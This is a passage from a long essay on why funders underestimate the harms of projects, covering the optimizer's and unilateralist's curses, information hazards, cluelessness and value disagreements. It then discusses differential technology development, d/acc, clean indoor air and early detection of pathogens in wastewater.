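This works only if the insurers know the risk is 1%. An insurer who believed it was 0.1% would charge 0.6, and the project would go ahead. Backers will look for the cheapest policy, which will tend to come from the most optimistic insurer. Insurers who underestimate common risks soon go out of business, but one who underestimates a rare catastrophe can look successful for decades. No insurer could pay for ruin. The remaining option is to keep such projects out of the market, but then someone has to judge their risks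 in advance, which is much of the work impact markets were supposed to save.

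## How the harm of a project gets underestimated

Mistakes in estimating a project's risks often don't cancel out, because people use those same flawed estimates to choose projects.

### The best-looking option

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who make an unbiased estimate of how well each project would do, and pick the project with the highest estimate, should expect it to do worse than they estimated. Even if the estimates are too high as often as they are too low, the highest one is more likely to be too high. *The best cause will disappoint you* (titotal, 2026) describes picking the highest estimate as the obvious way to choose between projects.

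In their simplest example, three projects all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the project with the highest estimate falls short of it by 0.85 on average. With 30 projects, the average shortfall is about 2, according to a textbook passage that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes.

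The curse is milder when the projects' true values differ, though by less than Smith and Winkler originally claimed. In 2007 they published a correction for a simulation error that had understated the disappointment. If the true values of the three projects are 1 unit apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the chooser picks the best project 73% of the time.

The same thing happens to estimates of harm. Suppose 30 projects each have a true downside of 10 units, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 3. The lowest estimate will average about 4, so a funder who picks the project that looks safest will think it less than half as harmful as it is. Ranking projects by U/D can be even worse. If a project has an upside of 100 and a downside of 10, and 9 of those 10 units come from one kind of accident, an analyst who overlooks the accident will report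 a ratio of 100 instead of 10. The project will then rank above others whose analysts were more careful.

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, meaning what one would have expected of a project of that kind before analysing it. If the true values of such projects vary around an average m with standard deviation σ_μ, and the errors have standard deviation σ_V, an estimate V becomes

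αV + (1 − α)m, where α = 1/(1 + (σ_V/σ_μ)²).

The more precise an analysis is, the closer its α is to 1 and the less its estimate shrinks toward the average. Suppose m is 0 and σ_μ is 10. If a rough analysis of one project has errors of 20, its α is 0.2, and an estimate of 40 shrinks to 8. If a better analysis of another project has errors of 5, its α is 0.8, and an estimate of 15 shrinks to 12. The second project now ranks higher, although its original estimate was lower.

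Shrinking an estimate can also change its sign. If projects of this kind do harm on average, with m = −5, a rough estimate of +15 becomes 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 5 = −1.

If every estimate is equally rough and every project has the same prior, the ranking stays the same and only the expectations fall. The ranking changes when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of coins. One box had an accurate label of 50. The labels on the other nine ranged from 36 to 60 and could be off by up to about 20. All nine held 45 coins, so anyone who took the box labelled 60 would have done better with the one labelled 50. *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* raises the worry that donors make this mistake when they compare causes, since estimates for AI safety research are far less certain than estimates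 for giving cash to poor people.

Other readers of the post asked where the prior should come from. It can come from the estimates themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper from 2007, notes that both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the projects as members of a group and estimates how much the group varies. For example, if a funder's estimates have a standard deviation of 22 and their errors have a standard deviation of 20, the true values must have a standard deviation of about 9, the square root of 22² − 20². Funders rarely know how large their errors are, so they use rougher discounts. GiveWell multiplies its estimate of the benefits of deworming by 0.13 because it doubts that the main result would replicate.

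The formula also assumes that values and errors follow normal distributions, which is a poor fit for rare disasters. If none of a hundred earlier projects had a catastrophe, averaging a new project with them won't add the risk of one to the estimate.

A funder can also overestimate the problem a project is meant to solve. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* models how people rank threats to humanity's survival. There is little evidence on these threats, and experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. In the model, people tend to overestimate the threats they rank highest. Projects aimed at those threats would then have less upside than they seem to, even if the estimates of the projects' harm were right.

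### The most optimistic person

A related problem arises when many people each assess the same project and any one of them can carry it out alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of HIV vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne strain. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details are soon widely known.

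Let V* be the true value of the project. Each of N people estimates it with an independent error, and acts if their estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that at least one person acts is

P = 1 − F(−V*)ᴺ.

If V* is −1 and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a single person goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that someone goes ahead is 58% with five people and 82% with ten. This is the *unilateralist's curse*, and it happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or makes biased estimates. The average of the ten estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the decision depends on the highest one.

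The clearest historical example Bostrom and his co-authors give is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The paper proposes a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the bias. They could start by sharing their data and reasons, though they may not know who else is in the same position, and they may still disagree afterwards.

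Someone who can't consult the others can ask what the project would be worth if their own estimate were the highest in the group. Careful bidders at auctions do something similar, because the winner is often the person who has most overestimated the prize. If the true values of projects also have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a lone person should act on any estimate above 0. In a group of two, each person should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and in a group of four, only on one above 1. With four people, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that someone launches a project worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

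People can also let the group decide, whatever they privately believe. The table shows how different rules would work for five people with the same errors as before.

| Rule | Chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a project worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
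| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

The majority vote does well because it follows the middle estimate. If a real vote is impossible, people can imagine one and act only if they think they would win. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists created a new procedure by agreeing to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

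It is less clear who should get a vote. Limiting the vote to people who could carry out the project excludes everyone else who would be affected. It also excludes people who never acquired the means to carry out the project because they thought it was so bad, so the remaining voters are likely to be too favourable.

The last row of the table shows the opposite case from the first. When everyone must consent, the most pessimistic person decides, and a good project fails 58% of the time with five people and 82% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council as an example, since any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Many vetoes reflect national interests, but some may come from honest disagreement about the common good. A cautious funder who lets any adviser block a grant makes the same mistake.

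### When to defer

Deferring to the group has drawbacks even when nobody has a veto. Bostrom and colleagues admit that if people had always followed their principle, it isn't clear that history would have gone better. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most of the others with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the lone actors who turned out to be right better than those who turned out to be wrong. They also think other pressures may have made people too timid in the past, in which case the curse could have done some good by making action more likely.

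*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that those pressures are still strong. People conform, stay loyal to their friends, and fear punishment, so another rule against acting alone would mostly slow progress. Its examples of people who were right to act alone include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. These counterexamples are weaker than they look, because in the model everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about what will achieve it, whereas Tubman's opponents wanted to keep people enslaved.

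The post also mentions Ignaz Semmelweis, who fits the model better. In 1847 he realised that doctors could save patients by washing their hands, and infections on his unit fell sharply. His colleagues presumably wanted their patients to live too, but they came to see him as a crank, he lost his position, and the hospital gave up handwashing. One of the post's readers suggests a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," but Semmelweis's case shows that this only works if the group is willing to listen.

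Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for tail risks, poorly regulated areas, and new technologies. In the 1920s, for example, governments were not equipped to deal with pollution, so nothing stopped the inventor of leaded petrol from releasing it to the public.

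He adds that ordinary scientific review does little about tail risks. When critics challenged experiments that made flu viruses more dangerous, the researchers pointed to internal reviews and to reviewers whose priorities were much like their own. Such reviewers are likely to share the researchers' errors.

### Harms outside the project

A group that pools its estimates can still leave out a whole category of harm. Wiblin and Lempel (2018), in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, compiled a list of such harms for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. 80,000 Hours has since revised the article, and the current version describes six:

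- making a mistake through inexperience or poor judgement;
- damaging the reputation of a whole field;
- taking money, staff or attention from better projects;
- locking a field into a poor early choice;
- discouraging others from trying the same thing;
- making it harder for people in a field to cooperate.

Most of these harms fall on other people's work, so evaluating a project only by its own results misses them. Suppose a project is worth 20 units before counting these harms, and the rest of its field will produce 5,000. If the project has a 5% chance of causing a scandal that reduces the field's output by a tenth, the expected harm is 0.05 × 500 = 25 units, and the project's net value is 20 − 25 = −5. An unpublished novel doesn't carry this risk, because it wastes only the author's time.

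The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX is a well-documented case of reputational harm. Some supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good, recommended earning money to give it away. FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he was doing this. After prosecutors charged him with fraud in December 2022, the scandal set back the causes he had claimed to support.

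80,000 Hours gives another case from its own history. Early on, it got easy publicity by promoting high-earning careers as a way to donate more, though it was not confident that this was the best option. It later said repeatedly that most people should not choose such careers, but many people still think it mainly recommends them. Its announcement that it would research careers also delayed similar projects by others in the movement.

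These harms are worst where a problem is both important and neglected, which is also where a donor hopes to do the most good. When 80,000 Hours announced the original article, it said that the first few people in a field have an outsized effect on its reputation and direction. It now considers global health relatively safe, because the field is large and well established and its results are often measurable. It considers AI policy perhaps the riskiest area it recommends.

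A project may also have benefits that its own accounts leave out, such as attracting talented people to the field, but its backers have much more reason to look for those benefits than for the harms. 80,000 Hours also worries that cautious people, who need its warnings least, will take them most seriously.

### Information that nobody can take back

Some of the worst harms come from telling people something true, a risk Bostrom calls an *information hazard*. For example, someone who learns that a new technology could be used as a weapon may want to warn the public so that politicians will act, but the warning could also give the idea to people who would use the technology that way.

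In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting a uranium atom releases more neutrons than it takes to cause the split. He saw that this could allow a chain reaction and an enormously powerful bomb, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared Germany was working on such a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. By the time he left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the first atomic bombs, he believed he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

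Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether Rotblat was wrong to speak. Other scientists were doing similar experiments, so his silence might have gained little time. The case does show that a judgement about secrecy can depend on guesses about strangers, and that little can be done if those guesses change after someone has spoken, since Rotblat could leave the project but couldn't take back what he had told his colleagues.

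They give a second example from the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy let a small elite make policy without public scrutiny. The staff had considered that publication might help other countries get the bomb, but judged that the benefits were greater.

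Information hazards make the unilateralist's curse harder to deal with, because consulting more people spreads the information further. One solution is for a small group to decide under rules agreed beforehand. After two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such risks and to seek outside advice before publishing.

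### Effects that nobody can foresee

Even a very thorough estimate covers only a small part of what a project will cause. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman used this to argue against *consequentialism*, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* explains, many acts affect which people will later exist, and the effects of those people's lives keep spreading for as long as there are people. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. If consequentialism were true, we could hardly know whether even Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. We do know that he did, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

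The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), shows that even a small act can have such effects. Helping an old lady across the road slightly delays her, the helper, and everyone they meet. If one of those people was going to conceive a child that day, a delay of a few seconds will almost certainly mean a different child. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, then depends partly on the walk across the road.

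Greaves argues that the number of people an act affects grows with each generation, so its effects don't fade with distance as some philosophers have hoped. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. Suppose helping the old lady is worth 1 unit and has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The later effects will typically add up to about 80 units in one direction or the other, and the chance that helping her made the world better overall is 50.4%.

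There is still a reason to help her. For each way helping could lead to a disaster, not helping could lead to one just as easily. The unforeseeable effects then add nothing to the difference in expected value, so helping is better in expectation by the foreseeable unit of good. Lenman objects that this relies on the *principle of indifference*, which says that people should give possibilities equal probabilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another.

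The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If someone knows only that a book's cover has a single colour, the principle seems to give a probability of one half that the cover is red, since it is either red or not. But if they list ten possible colours, the principle gives one tenth. Greaves thinks the principle is still safe to use in cases like the old lady's, where neither act has any particular connection with the later disasters.

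This defence works for a project's expected value but not for its U/D ratio. Suppose the lamp trial, with its ratio of about 53, also has unforeseeable effects that are equally likely to be worth +10,000 or −10,000. Its upside becomes about 5,025 and its downside about 4,975. The expected value is still 49.05, but the ratio falls to 1.01. The claim that a project has "almost no downside" can therefore apply only to its foreseeable effects.

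Greaves thinks some cases are harder, and calls them cases of *complex* cluelessness. In these cases there are specific reasons to expect large long-run effects in both directions, and no obvious way to weigh them. For example, a health programme might make a country's population larger or smaller in the long run, and either could be good or bad for later generations. The principle of indifference doesn't help, because the reasons on each side are different and nobody has grounds for calling them equally strong. If the long-run effect is either +1,000 or −1,000, and the evidence supports any probability of the good outcome from 0.45 to 0.55, the expected effect could be anything from −100 to +100. Even with a foreseeable benefit of 10 added, the total could be positive or negative. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and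 that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

Several replies defend consequentialism without making projects easier to judge. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. He thinks that if the possibility that we know nothing isn't a good reason to deny that the world exists, then ignorance of consequences isn't a good reason to deny that they matter. *Consequentialism and cluelessness* similarly separates what matters from whether we can track it. A funder could accept both points and still not know whether a grant will do more good than harm.

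*Clues for consequentialists* is more practical. It argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the effects of a single act. This argument favours projects that resemble many earlier ones with good results, but it gives less guidance about a new technology.

*Unawareness* is a further difficulty, because people can't give even a low probability to an outcome that has never occurred to them. 80,000 Hours calls such outcomes "unknown unknowns" and warns that someone's whole way of thinking about a problem may be wrong. The people who plan a project usually spend more time imagining how it could help than how it could hurt, so the outcomes they have missed are probably worse on average than the ones they have listed. This is a reason to doubt that the unforeseen benefits balance the unforeseen harms.

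### Losses that depend on values

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether a project does harm. *Suffering-focused* views give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and under the strictest of these views, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. This disagreement matters most for projects that reduce the risk of human extinction.

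Suppose that if humanity survives, the future will contain 990 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering. If suffering counts w times as much as happiness, the future is worth

990 − 10w.

Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally values survival at +980, while someone who gives suffering 200 times as much weight values it at −1,010. The value turns negative once suffering counts more than 99 times as much as happiness. A project that prevents extinction is therefore an enormous benefit by the first person's values and an equally serious loss by the second's. Both the benefit and the loss could become vastly larger if people or their machines one day settle other planets.

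In practice the reversal is less clear. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might kill most people without causing extinction, and the survivors could rebuild with worse institutions and crueller values. Preventing such a catastrophe might then reduce suffering as well as save lives. Someone with a suffering-focused view has to weigh this against the chance that the catastrophe would have ended human history and all later suffering. The answer depends on how likely civilisation is to recover and what it would be like afterwards, and nobody knows either with much confidence.

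Even people who expect the future to contain too much suffering have good reasons not to work for extinction. Nearly everyone else wants humanity to survive and has plans and relationships that depend on it. People who are unsure of their own moral views also have reason to avoid acts that would be terrible if those views were wrong. A common proposal is to prefer projects that are good whether or not one expects too much suffering, such as reducing the risk of cruelty or conflict if humanity survives.

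In the example, a project that halved the suffering would be worth +5 to the person who weighs happiness and suffering equally, and +1,000 to the person with a weight of 200. The future would then be worth 990 − 5w, so the weight at which survival becomes a loss would rise from 99 to 198. Anyone with a weight between those figures would now want humanity to survive. But someone who values survival at +980 gives up a great deal by spending money on a gain of 5 instead. If there is enough money, the two sides could agree to fund both projects, which together would be worth +985 to the first person and −10 to the second.

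### Checks before starting

Outside review is the most direct check on both curses. 80,000 Hours advises people to describe a project to others in the field and to drop it if a significant minority expects it to do serious harm. It doesn't see much reason to stop if others only think the project is a waste of time, which is a common reaction to new ideas.

Requiring several objections to stop a project avoids most of the damage a veto would do. Suppose ten reviewers have the same independent errors as before, and it takes three objections to stop a project. A project worth +1 is blocked 20% of the time, compared with 82% if one objection is enough. A project worth −1 almost never gets through. The reviewers need to come from different backgrounds, or their errors won't be independent, and at least some of them should have nothing to gain from the project.

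Small trials catch common harms cheaply, but as in the ten-project example, a clean record is little evidence against rare ones. A small trial can also be irreversible, as it was when Austin released only a dozen or two rabbits. A better test is whether someone could undo the project if it went badly, how long that would take, and whether anyone would notice the problem in time. An organisation can usually cancel a pilot, but it will find it much harder to shrink after hiring too quickly, or to correct the first impression a media campaign has made on millions of people.

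Finally, the planners can write down the worst plausible outcome before they start, along with its probability, its rough size, and which groups would bear the loss. For a lamp trial, this might be a 2% chance that the lamps irritate residents' eyes and that the publicity puts other care homes off the idea for five years. A number makes the harm harder to leave out of the total and gives reviewers something specific to dispute. A funder that later compares these estimates with what happened will also learn how large its errors usually are, which it needs to know to shrink its next estimate by the right amount.

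## Choosing which technologies to speed up

These checks let planners stop their own projects, but not those in rival laboratories or other countries. If enough people can develop a dangerous technology, the unilateralist's curse suggests that someone eventually will. A funder who can't prevent this may still be able to help get a protection ready first.

Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), called this approach "differential technological development". He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, because a little smuggling does only a little damage, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal to humanity. People have some influence over how fast technologies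 develop, and perhaps over their order. In biology, Bostrom wanted to speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks this is too dismissive of bans. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he points out that the locks on his house won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He suspects that public opposition stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology, mostly by making them expensive to develop.

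Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviews many past bans and finds that none was completely effective. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decision. The 1995 treaty protocol against blinding laser weapons has largely held, and so have national bans on human cloning, for which there is little demand. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but code was too easy to copy. Sandberg expects that someone will eventually develop a deadly technology that is as easy to copy as code, so he wants protections developed first.

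### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's idea into advice for governments, companies and philanthropists. In a forum post about the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues define three kinds of protective technology:

- A *safety technology* modifies the dangerous technology itself. Carbon capture, for example, removes carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a coal plant.
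- A *defensive technology* reduces the danger without modifying its source. A vaccine leaves the virus as it was but makes people harder to infect.
- A *substitute technology* provides similar benefits with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace a coal plant.

Safety, defensive and substitute technologies each depend on different people to adopt them. A safety technology needs the cooperation of whoever owns the dangerous technology. In the 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks meant to prevent unauthorised use. According to Sandberg, resentment in the military delayed them for years, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros. Defensive technologies don't need an attacker's cooperation, but potential victims have to adopt them. Substitutes appeal only to people who want the dangerous technology's benefits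 and not its harm. A power company may be happy to switch to solar panels, but someone who wants a virus because it kills has no use for a harmless one.

Solar power is also the best evidence that people can speed up a protective technology on purpose. Sandberg notes that the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. After ten doublings, a module costs 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its original price. Early buyers have the most influence, because doubling a small total takes few sales. Concentrated effort probably produced the atomic bomb and the Moon landings at least a decade sooner, but each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget, which few protective technologies will ever get.

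A protective technology can be useful even if it arrives after a harmful one has spread widely, as *Differential technology development* (2022) points out. Coal plants, for example, were widespread long before solar panels were cheap. Sandbrink and colleagues regard the approach as one way of generating policy options, which governments should then weigh more broadly. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), gave the approach a less technical name.

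As Sandberg points out, the unilateralist's curse can help here. A beneficial protective project needs only one funder to recognise its value. But one mistaken funder can also start a project that only looks protective, so funders need a way to tell the two apart.

### The gap between danger and protection

A simple model shows what the order of arrival is worth. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a dangerous technology carries a 2% chance of catastrophe in each year between its own arrival and the arrival of a complete protection. If the gap is g years, the chance of catastrophe is

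P = 1 − 0.98ᵍ.

A ten-year gap between the danger and the protection means a chance of about 18%. Work that brings the protection forward by four years shortens the gap to six years and cuts the chance to 11%. But if the same work also brings the danger forward by five years, the gap grows to eleven years and the chance rises to about 20%.

Work that brings the protection forward by a years and the danger forward by b years changes the gap between them from g to g − a + b years. It reduces the risk only if a is larger than b. A funder who has estimated only a can't tell whether the project would raise or lower the risk.

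The two numbers are often hard to separate. Researchers who want a vaccine ready for a virus's next form may have to find out which changes would help it spread. In 2002, Bostrom thought people should pursue superintelligence early, partly because it could shorten the dangerous period between the arrival of self-replicating machines and the arrival of defences against them. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective, and wonders whether opinion has simply followed whichever danger people were discussing most.

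The model also assumes that the protection eliminates the risk entirely. If it only halves the yearly risk to 1%, bringing it forward by four years reduces the chance of catastrophe over the ten years from 18% to 15%, rather than to 11%. The remaining risk of 1% a year then adds up to a 50% chance of catastrophe after 69 years. Over a period that long, how much the protection reduces the risk matters more than whether it arrives a few years earlier.

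Forecasts of what a technology will do have often been wrong. Hiram Maxim, who invented an early machine gun, was asked whether it would make war more terrible. "No, it will make war impossible," he answered. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. His superiors saw no great military value in this, the censors let him publish, and American engineers later used a translation of his book to help design stealth bombers. Since military censors missed this use during the Cold War, a charity choosing which technologies to speed up will also miss some of their uses.

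Sandberg thinks forecasting is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell before anyone built an atomic bomb that it would be far more destructive than TNT, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. He thinks forecasting is also easier when a technology improves steadily or spreads slowly. His clearest example of differential technology development is encryption that can withstand quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so cryptographers are replacing it in advance. The new encryption needs to be in place well before such a computer exists, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once it does.

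Uncertainty about whether the danger or the protection will arrive first reduces the value of speeding up the protection, even if the forecast is unbiased. Suppose the protection is equally likely to arrive ten years after the danger or before it. Bringing the protection forward by four years cuts the risk by 3.4 percentage points on average, half as much as if the ten-year gap were certain. That may still be worth paying for, but a funder should compare it with the gain from a protection against a danger that already exists.

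### Defence without central control

The best-known programme of this kind is d/acc. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, coined the slogan and set out the idea in a 2023 essay on technological optimism. The "acc" stands for "acceleration", and the "d" stands for several words, including "defensive", "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) reviewed the programme's first year.

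He divides defence into four areas. Physical defence includes solar panels and batteries, which can keep a town running when the grid fails. Biological defence includes vaccines and clean indoor air. Cyber defence includes *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. For example, a person can prove they are over 18 without giving their date of birth. Information defence includes prediction markets and Community Notes, the system that lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts.

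Buterin wants tools that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He describes such tools as naturally better for building and protecting than for destroying, which is close to the definition of an asymmetric weapon. He links defence to decentralisation because he thinks free societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he argues, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a protector who stays in power permanently.

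He also thinks central authorities are often a source of danger. He says that virus research funded by major governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, a claim still in dispute, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. A decentralised defence is less exposed to such mistakes, since a school can buy an air filter without waiting for officials to agree that it needs one. But some defences work less well without central coordination, such as a vaccination campaign, where someone has to decide who gets the first doses.

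It is hard to say how much d/acc has achieved. Buterin reports progress on open-source vaccines, whose recipes anyone can check, and on cheap medical imaging. He also counts Community Notes and prediction markets among its successes, but both are older than the slogan. More direct results include a day of talks at Ethereum's 2024 conference, where people from the different areas met, and "def/acc at EF", a programme for founders of defensive start-ups at Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start businesses. Buterin's own fund, Balvi, supports work on Covid and future pandemics.

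The programme has no obvious source of money beyond donors and sympathetic investors. Buterin wrote in 2023 that maximising profit would not produce the right technologies, but Nielsen notes that he didn't specify what should change in the market. The LessWrong post *reply to vitalik on d acc* objects that d/acc relies on its followers to build only what meets its criteria and to approve of others who do the same. The writer doubts that such a culture would outlast those followers, because incentives often shape culture. This seems right for commercial products. A restaurant that cleans its air pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people its customers would otherwise have infected later. Building codes could fix that, but they would require some central control.

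### Shields that help attackers

D/acc needs a way to tell which technologies are defensive, and Nielsen argues that this is often unclear. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against long-range missiles. Many analysts thought this seemingly defensive technology could encourage attacks, because a country safe from retaliation would be more likely to strike first. Conversely, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack requires weapons that can destroy cities, but its purpose is to prevent anyone from using them.

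Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance, though he points out that they can help an attacker, because one group could deny them to another or vaccinate its own side before releasing a disease. People disagree more about geoengineering, or deliberate changes to the climate. Some see it as a defence against global warming. In a later paper, Bostrom gave forms of geoengineering that would let a single person drastically change the climate as an example of what not to develop.

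A protective technology can also move harm to someone else. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post about safety technologies, gives the examples of large cars, which shift the risk of a crash onto people in smaller ones, and flood barriers, which can increase erosion on neighbouring land. People who buy such technologies will report that they work, even though the harm has moved to others.

Nielsen considers some cases clearly protective, such as improvements in aircraft safety and flame-retardant building materials. The second example is less clear, since asbestos was a popular flame-retardant building material. He concludes that people from different backgrounds should keep reassessing whether a line of work is protective. They can do this for any technology by asking what it does, how well it works, and what an attacker could gain from it.

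### Clean indoor air

An infected person breathes out tiny particles that carry the virus, and in a closed room they build up. Ventilation replaces the air, filters trap the particles, and germicidal ultraviolet light damages the virus's genetic material so it can no longer reproduce. We can express the effect of each in air changes per hour. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of live virus is inversely proportional to this number, so going from two air changes an hour to eight reduces the concentration to a quarter.

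When the dose is large, cleaner air reduces each person's risk of infection by a smaller proportion than it reduces the dose. In a standard model, someone who inhales a dose D is infected with probability 1 − e⁻ᴰ, where a dose of 1 infects 63% of people. Cutting the dose by three quarters, from 0.5 to 0.125, reduces the risk from 39% to 12%, but the same proportional cut from 4 to 1 reduces it only from 98% to 63%. Clean air therefore protects people much better against ordinary transmission than against an attacker who releases a large amount of virus in one room, though it would still slow the spread from the first victims to everyone else.

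Small reductions across many buildings can add up to a large effect on an epidemic. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each infected person infects three others, that 80% of these infections happen through shared indoor air, and that cleaner air prevents 60% of those. Each infected person then infects 3 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) = 1.56 others. The epidemic shrinks once that number is below 1, so masks, tests and other measures have to prevent 36% of the remaining infections, rather than the 67% needed without cleaner air. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that heavy air filtering has already slowed, and that dies out when 60% of people wear a mask if a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive.

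Buterin gives no evidence that clean air would work this well, and the experimental evidence is mixed. In one of the best animal experiments, Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a ward of tuberculosis patients in a Lima hospital to cages of guinea pigs. About 35% of the animals were infected when the air was untreated, compared with about 10% when ultraviolet lamps were on in the upper part of the ward. But the guinea pigs were exposed only through the piped air, whereas people also infect each other at close range and in rooms without lamps.

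A trial with people found a weaker effect. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) installed germicidal lamps in shared areas of four Australian care homes and compared periods with the lamps on and off. There were about 9% fewer respiratory infections with the lamps on, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 23% fewer to 9% more. A secondary analysis found a reduction of about 12%. Both estimates are far below the 60% in the illustration, though they don't rule out a useful effect, and lamps in every room might do better.

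An attacker would gain very little from clean air. Nobody can turn a filter into a weapon, and the knowledge needed to build one doesn't help anyone to make a virus. Clean air could help an attacker mainly in the way Nielsen describes for vaccines, because a group with well-protected buildings would have less to fear from a disease it released itself. That advantage disappears as more of its intended victims get clean air too. In the earlier formula for releasing a tool, h is close to zero, so release is worthwhile almost regardless of who the users are. The doubt is about g, the size of the benefit.

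### Early detection of pathogens

People shed many viruses into sewage, often before they feel ill, so a laboratory can find an outbreak by testing wastewater. In 2013 Israeli health officials found wild poliovirus in sewage although nobody had been paralysed. Most people who catch polio have no serious symptoms, so doctors alone might not have noticed the outbreak for months. The officials gave oral vaccine to children across the country, and no cases of paralysis followed.

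The Israeli laboratories were looking for a virus they knew. To find a new one, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in a sewage sample and look for something unfamiliar that is becoming more common. This is harder because any one virus makes up only a tiny fraction of that material.

Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, a warning three weeks earlier comes when about 38 times fewer people are infected. But exponential growth also limits how much time a more sensitive system gains. If ten times as much sequencing lets a laboratory detect a virus when a tenth as many people have it, the warning comes 3.3 doublings earlier, which is only 13 days, and those days help only if someone uses them to respond.

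Officials may also start ignoring alarms if most are false. Suppose a hundred sites each run one test a week, and a test gives a false alarm one time in a thousand. The network would then produce about five false alarms a year, or about a hundred for every real pandemic if pandemics come once in twenty years. A second, independent test would remove nearly all of them but would add a short delay.

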